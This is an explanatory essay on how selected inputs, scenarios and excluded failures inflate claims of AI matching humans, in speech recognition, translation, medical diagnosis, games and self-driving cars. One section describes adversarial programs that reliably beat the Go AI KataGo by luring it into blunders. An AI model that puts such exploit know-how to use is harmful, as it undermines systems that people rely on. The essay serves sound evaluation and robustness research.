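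Microsoft was more careful in its own announcement, where Huang listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents, and speaking styles and languages with little training data as unsolved problems. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues also qualified the 2016 claim when they published it in a journal. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* describes the human baseline as commercial bulk transcription and says that systems approximate parity "given sufficient matched training data", which is the main qualification missing from the press reports.

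### Accents, dialects and difficult recordings

Later studies tested some of the inputs on Huang's list. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the clips by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15% respectively. Error rates exceeded 50% on 23% of clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of clips of white speakers.

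The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attribute it to how the systems process sound rather than to differences in vocabulary or grammar. Accuracy depended heavily on who was speaking, but the study doesn't show how far the systems were behind people, because it used human transcripts as the correct answers and didn't measure a separate human error rate. The 15% and 27% error rates also can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 5.1%, which came from a research system tested on other recordings.

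Newer speech recognisers still make more errors on some accents than on others. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset they compared mainstream American or southern British speech with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the period in only two datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

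This design targets the worst case, so the gap for a typical accented speaker is smaller. Metzger and colleagues also excluded collections with many noisy or unintelligible recordings, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of accent but leaves accented speech in noise untested. They offer a plausible reason for the lack of progress: only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports considered accents at all.

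The evidence on difficult audio is mixed. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people generally did better than Google's recogniser and versions of Whisper on degraded recordings of New Jersey licence plate numbers. One character of a licence plate gives little help in guessing the next, so a model's knowledge of English probably helps it less than it does with sentences.

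*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that nine volunteers averaged 92% at repeating a target sentence when the position of the voices varied, while a speech recogniser's transcripts of overlapping speech were largely unintelligible. This is weak evidence about the best current systems, because that recogniser also had error rates above 80% in heavy noise, whereas the best models of de Oliveira and colleagues had error rates of about 5% in noisy conditions.

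*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems on normal and whispered speech. On normal speech, every system has an error rate between 0.8% and 2.5%. On whispered speech, four systems leave out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others leave out at most 3%. Several leading systems, including Google's Gemini and ElevenLabs, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some failures also occur outside the speech model. When the testers put a speech detector in front of one Whisper system, the detector discarded so much whispered audio that the error rate reached 42.9%.

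AI clearly meets part of the wider claim. The best recognisers now transcribe clearly read English better than ordinary listeners do, even in considerable noise, and whispering hardly affects several of them. In the 2025 studies, people did better with overlapping voices and strings without context, though not against the newest models. It is well documented that the systems handle some accents better than others, but listeners also make mistakes with accents they don't know, and these studies lack the human scores needed to say who is ahead.

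### Microsoft and the translated news

Microsoft made a second parity claim in March 2018. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported that their system's translations were as good as professional translations and significantly better than crowd-sourced amateur ones. They used the Chinese–English news test from the 2017 WMT, an annual translation competition. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time.

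About half of the Chinese sentences in that test had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the wording of the original language, so translating it back into English is easier than translating what a Chinese journalist wrote. A reader could have discovered the translated sentences by reading the description of the data source, without running any experiment.

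Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare Microsoft's machine translation with a professional human translation. The translators saw either single sentences or whole articles, and judged either adequacy (whether the translation conveys the source's meaning) or fluency (whether it reads as good English).

| What the translators judged | Preferred the human | Preferred the machine | No preference |
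|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

The machine's apparent lead in adequacy on single sentences was not statistically significant, and the translators significantly preferred the human version when they judged whole articles. Single sentences can hide some errors, such as a company having one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, because each sentence may look fine by itself. The translators also preferred the human version for fluency, even on single sentences, which is a further problem for the parity claim.

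*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) separated the sentences by original language. Raters ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's when the source was originally written in Chinese, but found no significant difference when the source had been translated from English. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, scoring about 0.25 against 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures are low, so a single rater's preference means little, but the professionals were better at telling human and machine translations apart.

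Members of both groups later combined their evidence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than Microsoft's. It recommends having professional translators rate whole documents, and testing on texts originally written in the source language. It also recommends judging fluency as well as adequacy, and not heavily editing the human translations for fluency, because this can make them less faithful.

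These corrections do not always overturn the original claim. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examines claims from the 2019 competition with more context and more proficient raters. It rejects the claims for English–Russian and German–English, but not the claim of parity for English–German.

The competition has since adopted much of this advice. In 2024, professional annotators evaluated the translations, and the best systems were statistically tied with the human translations for several language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) subtitled their report on the next edition *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. For that edition, the organisers selected harder source texts, supplied them as whole documents, and had people evaluate translations for about half of the 30 language pairs.

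Microsoft's 2018 claim is therefore probably true of today's best systems for ordinary news in widely used languages, though its original evidence was too weak to support it. The claim that AI matches human translators in general also covers literature, contracts and languages with little training data, and a result on news is poor evidence for those. The newer tests can mislead in the other direction, because their organisers chose difficult texts. A low score on them will understate how well AI translates an average news article.

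### Very ill and very healthy patients

Medical researchers study selective inputs under the name spectrum bias, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. A diagnostic test looks more accurate than it is if researchers evaluate it only on people who are clearly ill or clearly healthy. Doctors mostly need help with the patients in between, such as those with early disease or a different condition that resembles it.

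Suppose a study of an AI system includes only patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers, and the AI is right about 90% of each. In the clinic where it will be used, the patients are more varied:

| Patients | Share of their group in the clinic | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ill: advanced disease | 40% | 90% |
| Ill: early disease | 60% | 80% |
| Not ill: healthy | 40% | 90% |
| Not ill: a similar-looking condition | 60% | 80% |

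Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the AI correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the AI correctly identifies. Both are 90% in the study. In the clinic, both are 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 80% = 84%. The error rate rises from 10% to 16%, although the AI has not changed.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the size of the effect from 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the two kinds of accuracy:

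$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

Studies that recruited ill patients and a separate control group gave odds ratios three times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of patients in ordinary clinical practice. In the example, the odds ratio also falls by a factor of about three, from 9 × 9 = 81 in the study to about 28 in the clinic. A threefold inflation of the odds ratio can therefore correspond to a difference of only six percentage points in accuracy, though this difference depends on the starting accuracy.

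The inflation varies a lot around the average. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, estimated a larger inflation, 4.9 times, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, but few studies had this design and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. These figures are a reason to distrust such a study, but they are too imprecise to correct its result.

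The bias also makes the AI look better relative to doctors if harder patients lower the AI's accuracy more than the doctors'. If a doctor in the example scores 88% with every kind of patient, the AI leads by 2 points in the study and trails by 4 in the clinic. A study that reports only the AI's accuracy can't show whether this happens.

### Reading the results by subgroup

A small group barely affects an average, even if the system does badly on that group. Metzger and colleagues give the example of VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech dataset in which accented English makes up 29 of 1,800 transcribed hours. If a system's error rate on those hours rose from 10% to 20%, its overall error rate would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points.

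Published subgroup results let a reader recalculate the average for a different mix of speakers. Microsoft's error rates in the Koenecke study were 15% for white speakers and 27% for Black speakers. The overall rate would be 15.6% if 5% of the clips came from Black speakers and 21% if half did. The developer of a call-transcription service could repeat the calculation with the proportions of its own customers, as long as their recordings resemble those in the study.

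The choice of subgroups matters too. Koenecke and colleagues found a median error rate of 38% for Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, but only 20% in Rochester, New York, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In a sample of clips, the Rochester speakers used far fewer features of African American English than the Princeville speakers did. Breaking the results down by dialect therefore explained more of the errors than race alone.

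Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined how individual dialect features affect speech recognition errors. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Shortening a final consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", mainly affected the transcription of that word. Larger or better-trained models had lower overall error rates, but the effects of the two features did not consistently shrink, so a developer who tracked only the average could have missed that these problems persisted.

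Sometimes nobody has labelled the subgroups in a benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used a model's own predictions to sort questions into groups, then measured how evenly its accuracy was spread across them. Accuracy was much more uneven on some of the 19 multiple-choice benchmarks than on others. When the researchers removed overly similar questions to rebalance the benchmarks, accuracy shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, but stayed relatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. A headline about medical performance based on PubMedQA's average would therefore depend partly on how many similar questions the benchmark happened to contain.

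A score on a small subgroup can make a system look weaker or stronger than it is. If a system gets 36 of 40 cases right, its accuracy in the sample is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Someone who checks dozens of groups this size will find a few bad scores by chance, and can also miss a real weakness.

A breakdown also covers only the inputs in the dataset. The Microsoft researcher Geoffrey Zweig told Business Insider that the company's system was patterned on audio from a stable landline. Breaking down the Switchboard results therefore could not have shown how the system would perform on a poor mobile connection or an echoing drive-through speaker. To find these gaps, a reader has to compare the data source with the inputs the claim covers.

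## Checking which scenarios were chosen

Even with realistic inputs, a test can put the system in an unusual situation. This matters most for systems that act, such as game-playing programs and automated cars. Whoever sets up the test chooses the rules, the opponents, the streets and the weather, and any of these choices can favour one side.

A reader can check which scenarios were chosen by listing everything the testers fixed in advance. Next to each item, the reader can note what people normally face in the activity and which side the difference probably helps. The testers' reason for a restriction is often the best clue to which side it helps. If they left something out because the system couldn't handle it, the restriction almost certainly favours the AI. A later test without the restriction is better evidence than any guess.

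### Dota 2 with 17 heroes

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five defend bases at opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero with its own abilities. In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as superhuman performance on a difficult task. An earlier version had lost to professional teams at the game's annual championship in August 2018. The rules in 2019 still differed from those of the ordinary game:

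| What was fixed | OpenAI Five's version | Ordinary play | Side it probably favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | 17 to choose from | 117 to choose from | AI |
| Items | None that give a player control of several units | All allowed | Unclear |
| View | The program receives all its information at once | Players click around to find it | AI |
| Buying items | Rules written by the researchers | Players decide | Unclear |
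| Game version | Current | Current | Neither |

The researchers left out the items because supporting them would have been technically complicated. But the items involve controlling several units at once, which a machine might do well, so it isn't clear that leaving them out helped the program.

The small hero pool is a more serious restriction. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days and supported only these 17 of the game's 117 heroes, whereas OG's players had prepared for the much larger game and could not surprise it with an unfamiliar hero. Each game uses ten heroes, which can be chosen in 19,448 ways from 17 and about 89 trillion ways from 117, so the restricted game allows roughly one in 4.6 billion of the possible sets. This fraction greatly understates how much of normal play the restricted game covers, because players choose some heroes far more often than others and skill with one set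 carries over to similar ones. Still, the win over OG is poor evidence about the full game, and nobody could test the wider claim because the program could not play the other 100 heroes.

OpenAI also let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, to see whether creative opponents could find a way to beat it consistently. The program won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams beat it at least once. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but leaving these out lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. Most of the teams were presumably much weaker than OG, but together they had far more chances to find a weakness. The claim of superhuman play therefore holds up well for the 17-hero game. A retrained version later won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the method could produce an even stronger player under the same rules.

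### StarCraft II with fewer restrictions

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight as one of three races, which need different strategies. According to Gizmodo, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, in a test in December 2018. DeepMind announced the wins the next month. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* notes that AlphaStar played only as the Protoss race and under more favourable conditions than in later tests. All the games were on one map, and AlphaStar could see every visible part of it at once, while the professionals had to move a camera.

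In a live match that January, Komincz beat a version of AlphaStar that had to move the camera, as he did. This was only one game, and the new version had trained for less time, so the loss doesn't show how much the wide view had helped.

Later that year, DeepMind lifted the main restrictions. AlphaStar played all three races on the game's official server, using the same maps as people and viewing them through a camera. It also had tighter limits on how often it could act, which Wünsch approved. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the game's design assumes human limits on reaction time and speed, so a player without those limits is playing a different game. DeepMind (2019) reported that, under the new conditions, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level with every race.

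The later result covers more of the game but supports a weaker claim about how AlphaStar compares with professionals. Ranking above 99.8% of active players is far beyond ordinary human level, but the best professionals are in the other 0.2%. Enthusiasts went beyond the evidence when they took the January announcement to mean that AI had overtaken professionals at StarCraft II as a whole. AlphaStar remained very strong without the single race and the wide view, so sceptics were also wrong to attribute the wins entirely to those conditions.

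### Go against opponents looking for a weakness

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than people in normal games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained other programs specifically to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the best-known version, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo has formed. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it.

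The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack, the natural defence, did not remove the core weakness.

A program can have a high average win rate and still lose reliably to a particular attack, because the average depends on the mix of opponents, just as a test score depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against usual opponents and 3% against opponents who use the attack, in line with the KataGo result. If one opponent in 100 uses the attack, the program still wins 98% of its games. If half of them do, it wins 51%, and if they all do, it wins 3%. A guarantee against any opponent would have to be based on the program's worst win rate, which here is at most 3%.

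KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normally, but human experts can reliably beat it. Which of these facts matters depends on whether anyone is looking for weaknesses. Snow falls regardless of where a self-driving car drives badly, so the car's average crash rate is a sensible summary of its safety. People trying to get past a fraud detector will repeat whatever worked last time, so its average accuracy on past cases could be very misleading. OpenAI Five's four days of public games were an intermediate case, because opponents could experiment but had little time, and nobody had trained a program to beat it.

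### Driver assistance on easier roads

The choice of roads can affect a car's results as much as the choice of opponents affects a player's results in a game. Tesla's Autopilot controls steering and speed, but a person must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. From 2018, Tesla published the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot on and off. Drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so Autopilot would show more miles between crashes even if it made no difference to safety.

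Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, estimated how much of Autopilot's advantage came from the roads. A study of 28 cars, mostly Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which Goodall treated as freeways. For a sample of ordinary US drivers, the freeway share was only 28%, and crashes per mile were 2.01 times as frequent on other roads. If f is the share of miles on freeways, a driver's overall crash rate is proportional to

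$$f + 2.01\,(1-f)$$

This comes to 1.73 for the ordinary mix of roads and 1.07 for Autopilot's. Average drivers on Autopilot's mix of roads would therefore have about 38% fewer crashes per mile than the national average, so a driver-assistance system with a crash rate 38% below that average might be no safer than ordinary driving.

Goodall's main comparison was with Teslas driven without Autopilot but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Those cars did 30% of their miles on freeways. The adjustment rescales both crash rates to the ordinary mix of roads:

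| Crashes per 100 million miles, early 2021 | Autopilot | Safety features only | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 23.9 | 48.8 | 51% |
| Adjusted for road type | 38.6 | 49.5 | 22% |

Averaged over the 11 quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, Autopilot's advantage fell from 43% to 10% after the adjustment. In two of those quarters, the adjusted crash rate was higher with Autopilot than without it.

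Tesla owners also differ from other drivers. Less than 1% of the owners in one survey were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of US licence holders, and drivers of that age crash about twice as often per mile as the average driver. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Tesla drivers with the general public, but makes little difference when comparing Teslas with and without Autopilot if the same people drive with and without it.

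These adjustments are rough. Much of the data on road use came from around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the ratio of 2.01 also applied to Teslas. Drivers often switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in a lane, so the adjusted figures may still make Autopilot look safer than it is. Goodall also couldn't compare Tesla's crash rates directly with the public's because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear. Even perfectly adjusted figures would cover the software and its human supervisor together, so they would be weak evidence of how well the software would drive alone.

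The published figures can change too. Goodall's *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022, replacing three categories of driving with two. Anyone quoting the figures should therefore record which version they used.

### Waymo and the operational design domain

Waymo's robotaxis need no human driver, so their crash rates measure the automated system's driving, although remote staff can give it information in unusual situations. The robotaxis drive only within their operational design domain, the conditions they were designed to handle, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. SAE International, which sets standards for the car industry, calls a vehicle Level 4 if it does all the driving within such a domain. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere and in any conditions, but none exists.

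A limited domain is a problem only if the claim or the human baseline extends beyond it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that dividing crashes by miles does not make a comparison valid, because the result also depends on the benchmark, the location and the operational design domain. Waymo deals with much of this by building its human benchmark in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates.
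2. Keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. For injury crashes, add an estimate of those that people never reported to the police, which is 32% of the total.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Compared with the benchmark, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone:

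| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The human rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so matching the location matters a great deal. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would show 66% fewer injury crashes instead of 90%. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage about 74%.

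Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95% figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

### Independent checks and criticisms

Waymo collects much of this evidence itself. According to Gizmodo, critics object that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company highlights, and Waymo replies that the papers are peer-reviewed and the raw data is available. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has since done its own analysis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal crash reports and covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, but it still relied on Waymo for the mileage.

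Automated-vehicle companies had to report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% met or might have met this standard, and the researchers included the uncertain cases in the AI's crash count. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than people, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. These judgments were subjective, but the result is in the same direction as Waymo's.

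The results for individual cities need more care. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. For San Francisco, the human data covered the wider region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove roughly within the city. Teoh and colleagues found a human injury-crash rate of 1.27 per million miles in that region, compared with 6.71 in Waymo's benchmark. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a factor of about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold difference. The wider area probably explains much of the rest, though gaps in California's location records may also contribute. If so, the IIHS comparison understates how well Waymo does against people on the same streets.

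Other differences could favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo drove more on slow streets, though shares of crashes don't directly measure shares of miles. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's lead, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as in injury crashes.

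Gizmodo also objects that Waymo did almost none of its driving on freeways before November 2025, whereas people do about a quarter of theirs there. This limits what the figures can support, but it doesn't bias the comparison, because Waymo's benchmark also excludes freeways. Goodall's data show about twice as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them, so city streets aren't the easier setting by this measure. The figures also can't support much of a claim about driving in snow, because the cities in the comparison get hardly any.

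The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It is the right baseline for estimating the effect of replacing typical driving with Waymo, but showing that Waymo drives better than a careful, sober person requires a stricter one. Comparing Waymo with newer cars is a partial check because many of them have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones, so the age of people's cars explains little of the gap.

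It is too early to make a separate claim about deaths. At the human rate in the IIHS study, drivers would have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. A system that halved the risk would have about three, but a system only as safe as human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

Poor matching can also make AI look worse than it is. In July 2026, a group at Hunter College compared Waymo's nationwide crash rate with that of New York City's taxi and ride-hailing drivers. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, the findings showed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but more that killed or seriously injured someone. Professional drivers are a reasonable baseline for a robotaxi, but the two groups drove in different places. The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of problems with the city's data, according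 to an editor's note on Nessen's (2026) article for the news site Gothamist.

None of this evidence shows that robotaxis in general are safer than human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes those companies by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, but this method can't measure how often either crashes.

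The evidence supports a narrower claim, that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on surface streets in the areas where they operate. That claim covers nearly the same driving that was tested. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey similarly says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Extending the claim to freeways or snowy cities will require new miles driven there and human crash rates for those conditions. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, have already calculated separate human crash rates for freeways, so the freeway comparison can begin once the cars have driven enough miles there.

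## Checking which failures were removed

A test with realistic inputs and scenarios can still overstate a system's performance if the score leaves out some of the system's failures. For example, testers may exclude unreadable photographs and crashed runs, and graders may throw out disputed questions. A system can also remove cases itself through abstention, which means refusing to answer or process them.

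Suppose a system receives 1,000 cases, rejects 200 and gets 760 of the other 800 right. It is right on 95% of the cases it answered and 76% of all cases. If people get 90% of all 1,000 right, the AI appears to lead by 5 points when scored only on the cases it answered, but trails by 14 points when scored on all of them.

The enthusiast's comparison is unfair because the two scores cover different cases. If the rejected cases are hard for people too, people might get 94% on the 800 accepted cases and 74% on the 200 rejected ones, which averages 90%. The AI would then lead by only 1 point on the cases that both answered.

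The sceptic's figure treats every refusal as an error, which is too harsh if a person takes over. People would get 148 of the 200 rejected cases right, so the AI and its human backup would together get 908 of the 1,000 right, slightly more than people alone, with a fifth of the human work. A refusal is acceptable when the claim is about the AI and its backup together and someone competent receives the case in time. It is a failure if the claim is that the AI does the job alone, or if nobody is there to take over.

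### Accuracy at different answer rates

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the developer decides how confident the system must be before it answers. Raising this threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more cases unanswered. The system in the example might perform like this:

| Cases answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered cases | Right, as a share of all 1,000 |
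|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% | 86% |

Plotting accuracy on answered cases against the share of cases answered gives a curve. It slopes down if the system's confidence is a good guide to which answers are right, and is flat if the confidence is worthless. A developer who publishes only one point on the curve can choose a flattering one, so a fair comparison between two systems uses the same answer rate for both. Comparisons with people should also match answer rates, because people can put off answering by asking for another scan or a second opinion.

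The best threshold depends on the cost of mistakes. Say a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs w, and a refusal is worth 0. Answering pays on average if the chance p of being right satisfies

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

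### Guessing on a test of facts

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks AI models for facts about subjects such as law, health and business, and lets them decline to answer. The current version has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or only partly answered.
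- The net score is the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong.

At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table fills in the rest of their results from the published figures, which include Gemini's hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini's row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Right when it gave a full answer |
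|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |

Claude gives more correct answers, some of which may be guesses, but it also makes over four times as many false statements as Gemini. Which model is better depends on w. Claude is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good, for example when the user will check every answer anyway. If wrong answers do more harm than that, Gemini is better.

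Accuracy alone can hide this difference. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy on the original version of the benchmark, at 39%. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions that they answered wrongly, were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 was therefore wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%.

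A hallucination rate also needs care, because it is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it fails to get right, including any it declines, not out of all its answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a rate of 59% at maximum effort in November but ranked second for accuracy. If a model gets 65% of the questions right, a rate of 59% means it is wrong on 59% of the other 35%, or about 21% of all questions. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older version of the test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

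### Eye screening and unreadable photographs

In medicine, the consequences of a refusal depend on what happens to the patient next. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects the disease from photographs without a doctor interpreting them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

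*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed all the procedures. Specialists at a reading centre diagnosed 852 of them from more detailed images, and these diagnoses served as the correct answers. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the 852 and rejected the photographs of the other 33.

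Among the 819, the system detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The trial reported the 33 rejections openly, as a separate "imageability" rate of 96.1%, but left them out of sensitivity and specificity. Ten of the 33 had the disease. There are at least three ways to count them:

| Treatment of the 33 rejected patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
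|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87% | 556/621 = 90% |
| Counted as errors | 173/208 = 83% | 556/644 = 86% |
| Counted as referrals to an eye specialist | 183/208 = 88% | 556/644 = 86% |

Counting rejections as errors would put sensitivity slightly below the trial's target of 85%, though still above the 75% it was designed to rule out. Counting them as referrals would raise sensitivity slightly above the published result but add 23 unnecessary appointments. The last row is the most realistic if the patients actually see a specialist. That is a big assumption, because fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams, according to Abràmoff and colleagues.

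The other 40 missing patients had no completed diagnosis from the reading centre. When the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. This worst case did not include the 33 rejections.

Staff also worked hard to keep rejections down to 4%. They could try three times to get usable photographs, then dilate the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more times. Almost a quarter of patients needed the drops, so a clinic that couldn't use them would probably have rejected far more. About 48% of the patients left out of the analysis had a lens that was clouded or could not be graded, compared with 10% of those included.

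Doctors would not necessarily have done better. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by examining eyes directly. Those studies involved other patients, but even the 83% figure for IDx-DR is higher than all three.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examined how nurses used Google's system for the same disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. This isn't directly comparable with the 4% in the American trial, which was a share of patients rather than images. Many of the clinics could not darken the room enough to take good photographs. Patients without a usable image were told to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work.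 This frustrated nurses when they thought the eyes looked healthy. Rejecting blurred images may well have prevented wrong diagnoses, but accuracy measured only on the accepted images would not have reflected these problems.

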